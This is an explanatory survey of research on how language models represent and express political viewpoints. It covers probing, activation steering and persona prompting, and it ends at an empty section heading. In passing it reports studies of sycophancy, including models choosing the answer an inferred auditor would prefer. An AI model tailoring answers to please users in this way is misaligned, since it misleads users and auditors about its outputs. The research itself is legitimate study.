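# What language models can represent and what they express: how far prompting shifts their viewpoints

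## What is the difference between representing a view and expressing it?

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers build them from large collections of text whose authors disagree about almost every political and moral question, but the finished assistants express a much narrower range of views when a user doesn't ask for a particular one. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, gave 27 models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places a respondent on an economic and a social axis. With no role assigned, most of the models landed on the economic left and the liberal side. A user can also ask for a different view ("answer as a conservative"), and researchers who have tried this report anything from almost no change in the answers to a large one. These findings differ partly because the word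 "view" is ambiguous, since a model can contain detailed information about a position that it almost never states.

### Predicting text means predicting writers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). During pre-training, the first phase of training, developers run the model over books, news articles, code and forum threads. They adjust its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model.

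The identity of a writer is a strong clue to how a text continues, even though nothing in the procedure mentions politics or authors. "The top rate of income tax is" continues differently in a trade-union newsletter than in a business lobby's pamphlet, and a model that cannot tell the two apart will spread its probability over both continuations and predict each badly. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the same point about web forums, where a model has to simulate the participants, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions, to continue a discussion.

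Andreas built a toy example of this, using an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and contains ten statements. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labelling the articles by author type. A linear predictor could recover the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent position, but it had learned what each type of author believes and could write accordingly.

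Real text is messier, and Andreas concedes that real models do not infer their authors so cleanly. The paper's closest natural example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without star ratings. One of its neurons still tracked whether a reviewer liked the product, and forcing that neuron's value up or down changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

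Researchers now usually call such a modelled writer a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. In this view, a base model is a mixture of speakers. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) adds that, with unlimited scale and representative data, the model's distribution would approach that of human-authored continuations. Real corpora are limited and unrepresentative, so the model may have learned a viewpoint poorly if few people wrote it down.

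### What post-training changes

A base model makes a poor assistant. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model is likely to continue with another question, "What is the capital of Germany?". Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, called an instruction-tuned model. Developers usually begin by training on prompts paired with good responses. These pairs teach the model to answer questions, so it replies "Paris", a fact it had already learned. Timoneda cites work in which about 13,000 pairs, or even 1,000, were enough for the model to respond this way to unseen prompts. So few examples can hardly add much knowledge of the world.

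The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators rank several answers to the same prompt (between four and nine in the procedure that Timoneda describes), a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the general goal as

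maximise E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref a reference model that it should not drift too far from. The number β sets how heavily drift counts. Developers also use cheaper or more stable variants. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while group relative policy optimisation compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt.

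All of these methods change how likely a model is to give each response. If raters prefer a balanced overview to a blunt opinion, the model gives blunt opinions less often. Timoneda points out that somebody also has to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Developers write such decisions into documents like OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

Researchers disagree about how much of the base model's variety survives post-training. *The persona selection model* formally describes pre-training as learning a distribution over personas, and post-training as updating it to give more weight to personas that would have given the rewarded answers. The result is still a distribution, so the text in a conversation can still shift it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises this as a shift of weight towards the assistant that leaves the repertoire in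 place. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models* instead holds that post-training removes the model's natural flexibility to take on a personality that fits the context, because it rewards one consistent voice. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) provides some older evidence of a loss. It compared base models with their post-trained descendants on nine bodies of text, and the descendants were consistently worse at predicting the text, even after further training on prediction. This doesn't show which viewpoints suffered, if any, because the study measured prediction of text in general.

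### Prompts and temperature

After training, users can influence a model mainly through the text it receives. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, distinguish the system prompt, which carries general and persistent instructions, from the user prompt, which carries the immediate request. Companies write system prompts for their own products, and these prompts can address politics directly. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to never using system prompts to deliberately compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Timoneda also distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may include filters that block a request before it reaches the model. A refusal in a chat window is therefore weak evidence about the model itself.

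A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person or as someone who holds a certain view. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) uses the form "You are a/n [identity]". It distinguishes this from "I am a/n [identity]", where users describe themselves and the model may simply agree with them, a tendency known as sycophancy. Persona prompts vary a good deal in how much detail they give. Bianchi and colleagues began with little more than the word "left" or "right". The prompts in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) run to 70–250 words in the second person ("You believe..."), so that the model responds as the persona rather than just talking about it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) deliberately varies the level of detail, with bare labels in some conditions and several sentences of economic and social principles in others.

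The temperature setting controls how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. If a token has raw score z, its probability is proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more even. At zero it always takes the most probable token. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, which makes results repeatable but hides the less likely answers. Bianchi and colleagues wanted the probability of a "yes", and where a company did not disclose it, they asked each question ten times at the highest temperature available. Ten answers give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the true probability is 0.5.

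### Four meanings of "the model has this view"

Suppose someone claims that a model "has" the view that the top rate of income tax should be cut. (The tax examples here are illustrations, not test results.) The claim could mean four different things.

The claim that a model represents a view may mean that the view can be read from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. To test this, a researcher would run the model on articles for and against the cut, train a probe (a simple, usually linear, predictor) on the activations, and check whether it sorts unseen articles correctly. If it does, the activations contain the information, but it takes a further experiment to show whether that information influences the model's answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions of this kind in the activations, for four traits,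 appear very early in pre-training and survive post-training.

A model can also describe a view as someone else's. When asked what supporters of a tax cut believe, it replies that high tax rates discourage work and investment and drive high earners abroad. *Llama meets EU* (2024) makes this distinction in its questions, with one template about whether a particular party would agree with a statement and another about whether the model itself agrees. *PRISM* (2024), an audit method, likewise had every model describe the Political Compass Test to check that it could play the political roles the test involves.

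Arguing for the view on request is harder. Asked for the strongest newspaper column in favour of the cut, a model that can list the supporters' reasons might still write a weak one full of concessions to the other side. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt so that Claude could pass an "Ideological Turing Test" when asked for opposing views. A model passes such a test if it states a position well enough that its supporters would accept the account as theirs.

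A model's default position is what it answers when no instruction asks for a viewpoint. Asked whether the government should cut the top tax rate, it may say yes, say no, survey both sides or refuse to answer. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, so a model that works as intended could represent, describe and argue the case for the cut but never state it by default. Even a bare question is not quite neutral. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models which answer the person behind a default prompt would prefer, and 75% of the time they picked the answer associated with Democrats.

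*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) gives a formula for comparing how strongly a model expresses a persona by default and on request. Let s(x, y) score how strongly a response y to a situation x shows the persona, and let c be the system prompt. The expected expression of the persona is the average of s(x, y) over the model's responses to x under c. This average may be low when c is the ordinary assistant prompt and high when c explicitly asks for the persona.

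Timoneda's experiment shows why the four meanings need separate tests. Across 7,500 scripted conversations, all six assistants accommodated the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but Google's Gemma refused to take a position on abortion with any user. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is "a policy, not a missing capacity". The pizza result rules out a general inability to take sides, but it doesn't show how well Gemma could argue each position on abortion. Only asking Gemma for those arguments would settle that.

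None of the four meanings implies that a model believes anything. "View" is shorthand for a position on a question together with the reasons people usually give for it. Andreas argues that we have no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to have beliefs as a whole, and that beliefs belong to the individual authors it models in context. Marks and colleagues are willing to discuss the assistant character's beliefs, as a reader might discuss those of a character in a novel, but are wary of ascribing beliefs to the underlying model.

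### Answer distributions and the reachable range

Results can be compared using p(answer | prompt), the probability of each answer from a fixed list to a given question under a given prompt. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) took this approach with 200,000 persona descriptions, 62 statements and four permitted answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A forced choice hides refusals and hedged replies, so it is safer to count "no position" as an answer too.

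The reachable range of a class of prompts C is the set of answer distributions that prompts in C can produce from one model:

R(C) = { p(· | c) : c in C }

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) uses control theory to define a model's reachable set as all outputs that some input can steer it to, with or without a limit on the input's length. Optimised prompts of at most ten tokens made the model produce the correct next token of a Wikipedia passage at least 97% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes turned one of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar theoretical result. If language models perform Bayesian inference, then for any behaviour the model already has, some prompt amplifies it, though the theorem doesn't show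 how to find that prompt. Nearly any output may therefore be reachable if all prompts are allowed, so a claim about a model's range is informative only if it specifies which kinds of prompts are allowed.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two answer distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ | p(a) − q(a) |

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The table uses invented numbers for the income-tax question.

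| Answer | Default | "Answer as a conservative" | Survey of conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the top rate | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Keep it | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Raise it | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| No position | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The default and prompted answers differ by 0.27, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.15. These differences add up to 0.70, and the distance is half of that, 0.35. This is the displacement, how far the prompt moved the model. Proximity is how close the model came to the people it was supposed to resemble. The model started 0.65 away from them and ended 0.38 away. The gap shrank by only 0.27, although the model moved 0.35, because some of the probability went to "keep it", which already had at least as large a share as in the survey.

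Temperature can badly distort these measurements. At temperature zero, the model in the table would always answer "no position" by default and always "cut" under the prompt, so the measured displacement would rise from 0.35 to 1.

Other studies use different measures. Total variation distance ignores the order of the answers, so a move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" counts as much as a move to "strongly agree". Miehling and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the probability moves along the scale. Their steerability index measures how much closer prompting brings the model to the most extreme possible answers in the requested direction, as a fraction of the distance between the two extremes. A negative value means that the prompt moved the model the wrong way. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi instead had each model write essays in eight extreme political roles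 and measured the area of the political compass that the essays covered, which ranged from about 1% to 67%.

### The narrow-band claim

These definitions allow an exact statement of the narrow-band claim. It concerns an instruction-tuned model answering a set of contested questions, with prompts that name a viewpoint but don't supply its arguments or answers. It covers viewpoints that the model can describe accurately but whose holders answer very differently from the model's default. The claim is that, for most of these viewpoints, every such prompt leaves the model's answers closer to its default than to the holders' answers, or TV(p_prompted, p_default) < TV(p_prompted, p_holders). The invented model in the table falls just inside the band, at a distance of 0.35 from its default and 0.38 from the holders.

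If a single label reliably moved a model's answers most of the way to those of the people it names, that would count against the claim for that model and viewpoint. A shift under a richer prompt would not, because the prompt can supply part of the viewpoint itself. Bianchi and colleagues found that system prompts had little effect on most models, but that answers shifted clearly once the user prompt included political questions already answered from one side, which give the model some of the content. Low coverage of the political compass only partly supports the claim, which also requires that the model can describe the views it fails to reach. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi write that many models are "unwilling or unable" to present certain positions, but their measurements cannot distinguish a view that post-training suppresses from one the model never learned well.

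## Can models tell apart viewpoints they rarely voice?

Researchers who have a model's weights can search its activations for information about viewpoints that seldom appear in its answers. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, did this for American politics with three chat models: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. When a prompt asked for a statement on a policy issue without specifying a viewpoint, all three wrote liberal-sounding text on average. Their activations nevertheless separated conservative lawmakers from liberal ones, and changing those activations could make the models write more conservative text. The models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion weights each, so they are old and small by current standards.

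### How DW-NOMINATE scores lawmakers

To train a probe, researchers need examples whose correct answer they already know. Kim and colleagues took theirs from DW-NOMINATE, a scoring method that grew out of work by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal on voting records in the US Congress. Nourji (2026) explains in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that the method is based on the idea that legislators who vote together more often are probably closer in ideology. The method gives every legislator a position on a map and adjusts the positions until they reproduce the recorded votes as well as possible.

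The map has two dimensions. Political scientists usually interpret the first as a scale from most liberal (−1) to most conservative (+1), and the probing studies use this one. The second captures divisions that mattered in particular periods, such as regional or racial ones. Kim and colleagues used the scores of the president and everyone who sat in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), 552 people in total.

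### From a lawmaker's name to a score

Kim and colleagues gave the model one prompt for each of the 552 politicians. The prompt asked for a statement by the named person and supplied the start of the answer, "In 2019, [NAME] said that". They recorded the model's activations before it had written any of the statement. The probe's input is therefore the model's state just before it writes as a given lawmaker, and it doesn't depend on how convincing the statement would have been.

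A model of this type consists of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, components that gather information from earlier parts of the text. All three models have 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total, and each head produces 128 numbers for every token. A probe is a weighted sum of one head's numbers:

ŷ = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₂₈x₁₂₈

Here x is the head's output, θ the weights and ŷ the predicted DW-NOMINATE score. Fitting the probe means choosing the θ that minimises

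Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where yᵢ is the true score of lawmaker i. The sum of squares penalises wrong predictions. The term with λ penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training data. Kim and colleagues set λ to 1 and fitted a separate probe to every head. They trained on half of the lawmakers, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

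The measure of success was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the lawmakers matches the true order exactly and about 0 when the two are unrelated. The best single head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these figures to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885.

One of the 1,024 heads might predict well by luck, so Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the lawmakers and retrained the probes. The best heads then reached only about 0.15. They also replaced the weighted sum with small neural networks, which can pick up more complicated patterns. Llama-2's best result barely changed (0.855), Vicuna's rose slightly and Mistral's fell, so a weighted sum is evidently enough to extract most of the information.

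Party membership can produce much of the 0.85 correlation, so the figure does not show that the probe places each lawmaker precisely. If a probe separated Democrats from Republicans perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random, its rank correlation would already be 0.75, assuming the parties are equal in size and their scores do not overlap. Under the same assumptions, 0.854 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. The activations do seem to contain some information about which Republicans are more conservative than others, but much less than the overall correlation suggests.

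### News outlets and foreign politicians

Kim and colleagues next tested the probes on news outlets, without retraining them. They used slant ratings from Ad Fontes Media, an organisation that has groups of at least three analysts, with one each from the left, the centre and the right, score individual articles from American news sources. Each prompt named one of 400 popular outlets, such as Fox News, and stopped after the words "reported that". The 32 best heads predicted the outlets' slant with a rank correlation of 0.798 in Llama-2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. A memorised list of voting scores could not produce this result, because news outlets have no voting records in Congress.

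The probe did less well outside the United States. Its predictions from Llama-2's activations for 411 parties around the world correlated at 0.531 with their left–right scores in the Manifesto Project, an international dataset on political parties. The correlation was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. These national figures are rough because most countries have few parties.

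A probe trained on American data could fail abroad because the model has little information about foreign politics, or because foreign politics does not follow the American division. Nourji avoided relying on the American scale by training new probes for the European Parliament, using scores for 695 members who served between 1999 and 2004. These scores come from the same kind of vote analysis as DW-NOMINATE. The best heads reached 0.415 in Llama-2, 0.458 in Qwen-2.5 and 0.667 in Llama-3.1, compared with 0.833 to 0.881 for the 116th Congress in the same models. The age of the data can't explain the gap, because probes for US Congresses from the same years did about as well as those for the 116th.

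Nourji suggests that English-language training text probably mentions members of the European Parliament less often, and that much of the text about them is in other languages. The European left–right dimension may also fit poorly with the American one that dominates English-language text. Whatever the cause, these models separate left from right much less reliably among members of the European Parliament than among members of Congress. We therefore can't assume that a model has learned a mainly European viewpoint well and just doesn't express it.

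The heads that predicted best for Congress also tended to predict best for the European Parliament, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.92 across all heads. This means that the same components contain the information in both settings, but it doesn't show that they encode American and European ideology in the same way, since each setting had its own probe weights.

### Recognising a name or recognising a view

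All of these tests name a senator, broadcaster or party in the prompt. Kim and colleagues raise the concern that the models' training text probably included DW-NOMINATE scores. Even without memorising the scores, a model could have learned that Elizabeth Warren is a liberal Democrat, with only a vague representation of what liberal Democrats argue, and the probe would still place her correctly.

Nourji tested this by replacing the political prompt with one that only asked the model to reverse the letters in the name of a member of the 116th Congress. Probes trained on the resulting activations still predicted the members' DW-NOMINATE scores, with best-head correlations of 0.771 in Llama-2, 0.682 in Llama-3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen-2.5. Llama-2's figure is close to the 0.75 that party membership alone could give. Much of the original result may therefore come from recognising who the member is.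 The political prompt produced higher correlations in every model, but part of that gain could reflect more thorough recall of the same person.

Using pictures instead of names does not solve the problem. In a master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) applied a probe trained on politicians' names to the activations of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. On 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.54 with the members' DW-NOMINATE scores. For pictures that members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58. The result shows that the information isn't tied to the spelling of a name. But Zhang concedes that the model may recognise some of the faces, and a recognised face reveals a politician's party just as a name does.

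Text that names nobody is a better test. Kim and colleagues had the models write ordinary essays on issues such as immigration and abortion, and applied the lawmaker probe to every token. In a Mistral essay that presented both sides, the probe's output moved towards liberal where the text described immigrants' contributions and towards conservative where it described problems immigration might cause. The examples are selected, and Kim and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation to later work. The probe's zero point is also unreliable as a political centre. The probe's average output over these essays was slightly on the conservative side for all three models, although a separate rating of the models' opinion statements put them on the liberal side.

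### Statements on four axes

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, went further and attached the labels to statements instead of people. They started with 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning comment on each. They also gave up the single left–right scale. France's National Front shows why one might want to, since people commonly call the party far right although its economic policies lean left. Hu and colleagues used four axes:

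| Axis | Left pole | Right pole |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

They trained linear probes on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model's best probes classified 92% to 96% of new statements correctly, averaged over the four axes. Accuracy was lowest on the civil axis for every model, at 85% to 92%.

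This largely removes the objection about famous names, but there is another. GPT-4o wrote the comments from lists of keywords such as "progressive tax" and "deregulation", so a probe might succeed by detecting typical left-wing and right-wing vocabulary. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested statements from other sources, including a political quiz called 8values. The probes for separate axes remained highly accurate on these statements, while a probe trained on one combined left–right axis did worse. This makes it less likely that the separate probes detect only vocabulary. The prompts in the classification tests also ended with the words "The leaning is", which cues the model to work out a political label. The results therefore show that a model can sort such statements when prompted to do so, but are weaker evidence about what it computes without that cue.

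The four axes were more distinct in some layers of the model than in others. Hu and colleagues compared the directions for the different concepts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In layer 8 of Llama-3 8B, the directions for economic equality and civil authority had a similarity of 0.85, although the first is a left-wing concept and the second a right-wing one. By layer 28, the similarity had dropped to −0.17. The early overlap may reflect style rather than politics, because it appeared with a method that finds whatever varies most between the left and right comments. Still, a researcher who uses only one axis could easily confuse support for redistribution with support for censorship, or miss that a model has information about people who want both.

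### Does the model use this information?

None of these probe results shows that the model uses the information when it writes, as Nourji says about the European results. To test this, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the text changes too, a method called activation steering.

Kim and colleagues used the probe's own weights for this. While the model wrote, they replaced the output x of each selected head at every token with

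x′ = x + α σ θ

where θ is the probe's weight vector, σ the usual spread of that head's activations and α the strength of the push. A positive α should make the text more conservative and a negative one more liberal. The models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues, with α between −30 and 30 and between 16 and 96 steered heads. GPT-4o rated each statement on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. On a sample of 21 statements its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters, who included Democrats, Republicans and independents.

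The rated slant of the text correlated with α in all three models. With 64 or more heads steered, the correlation was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. These figures measure how consistently the slant shifted with α, not how far it shifted. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and weaker for free speech and trust in science.

Without steering, Llama-2 wrote a statement on immigration that supported a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. With steering at α = 20, it wrote one that called for merit-based, controlled immigration and warned against "socialism or globalism". The steered text on same-sex marriage was less coherent. It first said that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. When α was above 30 or below −30, fewer than 40% of the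 texts were coherent.

Steering also bears on the problem of names, because the weights came from prompts about named politicians but the prompts for the statements named only an issue. In a further test, Kim and colleagues gave Llama-2 neutral facts about two events from after its training data ended, a law on nuclear energy and the 2023 strike by American car workers. The rated slant still correlated with α, at 0.479 and 0.470 over 21 texts per event. Llama-2 supported the nuclear law whichever way it was steered, but it stressed the climate and disadvantaged communities when steered left and dependence on Russia and China when steered right. Recall of a politician's record can't explain these arguments. The facts in the prompt supplied some of the material, but the model had to choose which of them a liberal or a conservative would emphasise.

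Kim and colleagues tested different layers of Llama-2 and found that being able to decode ideology from a layer did not mean that steering it would change the text. Heads in the later layers predicted ideology well, with one in layer 26 reaching a probe score of 0.84. Yet steering layers 22 to 32 had practically no effect on the text's slant (a correlation of −0.022), while steering the earlier layers did (0.540). The later heads may contain a by-product that the model no longer uses, or too few layers may remain after them for the change to take effect. In either case, the researchers could not have worked out where to intervene from a high probe score alone.

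None of the 1,134 statements was generated by steering the model in a random direction for comparison. This is probably not a serious problem, because random steering might disrupt the text but would be unlikely to make it more liberal with one sign and more conservative with the other across many issues. A larger gap is that the model may not use this direction when no one is steering it. To show that a model relies on the direction when it imitates a conservative, a researcher would have to remove the direction and check whether the imitation gets worse.

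In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) also shifted models' political answers, in several languages, using a steering direction they found by a simpler method. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on one particular probe.

### Other political tasks

If the direction stood for political ideology in general, steering along it should affect more than the opinions a model states. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, the conference paper behind the thesis, tested this with Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. In one task, the models judged whether 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama-2 labelled most of the statements conservative when Zhang steered 32 of its attention heads strongly to the left, and most of them liberal when Zhang steered the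 heads strongly to the right. Zhang compares this to a change in point of view, since most other opinions look right-wing to someone on the far left.

Qwen mostly behaved the same way. Llama-3.1 usually did the opposite, applying the label "liberal" more often when steered left. Zhang interprets this as a sign that Llama-3.1 does not separate its own position from the one it detects in a text. Another possibility is that steering simply makes the word "liberal" more likely. The correlations between α and the average label are as strong as −0.99 in Llama-2, but each is calculated from only seven averages, one for each steering strength.

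Steering had a much weaker effect on simulated voting. Zhang asked the models how a liberal or a conservative would vote in a presidential election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of the steering. For the conservative persona, Llama-3.1 shifted in the expected direction and Qwen hardly changed, while Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered to the right. Zhang concludes that voting may depend on different representations from political discourse. In the thesis, Zhang also suggests that the persona prompt may fix the model's state so firmly that steering has little further effect.

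The question itself may also be part of the reason, because how a liberal would vote in 2020 is close to a factual matter. A model that knows American politics well should answer "Biden" whatever its own slant. An answer that doesn't change may therefore reflect competence, so the voting test is weak evidence against a general ideological direction, though the reversed result in Llama-2 is harder to dismiss.

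Hu and colleagues report a case in which steering changed a model's internal state but not the opinion it gave. They asked Mistral about raising taxes on the rich to provide for the poor, and used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. Without steering, the model tended towards a positive judgement. When it was steered to the political right, the middle layers tended towards "negative", but the last two layers switched to "subject", which could be the start of "subjective" in a reply such as "This is a subjective question". When asked about the legitimacy of inherited wealth, the same model did express the steered opinion, calling inheritance "a fantastic way to pass on assets". Slightly stronger steering on that question produced only disconnected words.

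## How far does a political instruction move a model's answers?

Activation steering requires access to a model's weights, and almost everyone without that access has to rely on the prompt. Researchers disagree about how far a prompt can move a model's political answers. In May 2026, Bianchi and colleagues reported that a system prompt asking for a left-wing or right-wing position changed little in most of the models they tried. Two months later, *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* reported that the system prompt accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in seven commercial models' answers. The two teams used different prompts and mostly different models, and they also measured movement differently.

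### How researchers measure movement

Miehling and colleagues based their benchmark on an Anthropic dataset of short statements sorted by trait, such as "agreeableness" or "politically liberal". They chose a trait and a direction, put k matching statements in the system prompt under the words "You abide by the following principles", and then asked the model whether it would say other statements from the same trait. Some test statements fitted the trait and others contradicted it, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would largely cancel out.

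Their steerability index for the positive direction is

γ⁺ = [ W(p, p⁺) − W(p_k, p⁺) ] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here p is the model's answer profile without principles, and p_k is its profile with k principles. The profiles p⁺ and p⁻ are those the model would have if every answer went one way or the other, and W is the Wasserstein distance. Miehling and colleagues call W(p, p⁺) the steering capacity, meaning how far the model can still move toward p⁺.

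Suppose a model endorses conservative statements 20% of the time by default, 50% of the time with conservative principles and 5% of the time with liberal ones. If we ignore the spread of the profiles, W is the difference between two percentages. The conservative index is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the liberal index is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The conservative index is twice as high, although the conservative principles moved the model only three eighths of the way to full endorsement and the liberal ones moved it three quarters of the way to zero. A low index can therefore mean that the model is hard to steer or that its default was already close to the target. Miehling and colleagues found that many of the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, had limited steerability, both because their defaults were skewed and because they moved more easily in one direction than the other.

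Measuring both displacement and proximity separates these effects. The next table uses an invented model scored on an economic scale from 0 (right) to 100 (left). The model's default score is 70, and the target is the end of the scale.

| Instruction | Answer | Displacement | Distance still to go | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer as a left-winger" (target 100) | 92 | 22 | 8 | 73% |
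| "Answer as a right-winger" (target 0) | 12 | 58 | 12 | 83% |

This model moved more than twice as far to the right as to the left and closed a larger share of the gap to the right-wing target, but it ended closer to its target when steered left. All three figures are correct, so a researcher who published only one could report that the model is easier to steer right or easier to steer left, depending on the figure. The end of the scale is also a crude target, because few real left-wingers or right-wingers would give the most extreme answer to every question.

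### Labels, topic lists and answered examples

Bianchi and colleagues started from 20 yes/no questions that Lester published in 1996 to measure support for economic and personal freedom. They used ChatGPT to expand the list to 200, had other models review the new questions and checked them all by hand. One question is whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art and entertainment. For each model, they compared the answers given under a left-wing instruction with those given under a right-wing one. Their results therefore measure the distance between those two sets of answers and don't include the model's default position.

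In the first experiment, the system prompt only named an ideology, as in "Answer based on a left ideology". Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed few of their answers, often in inconsistent directions. Gemma2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were clear exceptions. In the second experiment, the system prompt also listed positions on nine topics, including gun control, immigration and healthcare. The pattern hardly changed, although Bianchi and colleagues had expected the extra detail to help.

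They then put the political instruction in the user prompt instead, as four answered questions. In a left-wing set, the answer might be "yes" to whether the government should provide universal healthcare, or "no" to whether reform should focus on free-market solutions. They mixed "yes" and "no" questions at random so that a model could not succeed by copying the word "yes". These examples produced substantial shifts, mostly on economic freedom, which grew steadily as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

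This experiment moved the political content from the system prompt to the user prompt and also replaced a description of positions with a series of answers to imitate. Either change could explain the larger effect.

The system prompts had little effect on the average probability of a "yes", even in Gemma2 2B and the GPT-5 models. The answered examples substantially shifted both that probability and the count of most probable answers. Gemma2 2B and the GPT-5 models were again exceptions, shifting most by the count but only a little by the probability. A move from a 49% to a 51% chance of "yes" flips the most probable answer, so some of the apparent movement in these three models may come from questions where "yes" and "no" were almost equally likely.

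A further test by Bianchi and colleagues casts more doubt on the results. They reworded the questions so that "yes" meant less freedom instead of more. A model that had adopted a political position should have switched its answers. Instead, most models shifted more than before, in the wrong direction. Only Gemma2 2B and the GPT-5 models kept behaving as expected.

A change in how often a model says "yes" could produce this result. Suppose right-wing examples make a model say "yes" ten more times per hundred questions, regardless of their content. The model would then seem to move right on questions where "yes" means more economic freedom and left on questions where it means less. Bianchi and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The training data may have included similar questionnaires, or the models may be less inhibited when a question doesn't directly ask whether they hold a liberal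 view. The study did not test any of these explanations separately.

In their last experiment, Bianchi and colleagues mixed both versions of the questions, so that a constant preference for "yes" would cancel out, and gave the models nine answered examples in six languages. GPT-5 mini and nano still moved clearly on both axes. Most of the other models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, moved little, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that newer frontier models adapt reliably while small and older ones don't. The evidence comes mainly from the two GPT-5 models. Gemma2 2B, which is both small and old, contradicts the conclusion.

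### Persona paragraphs in seven commercial models

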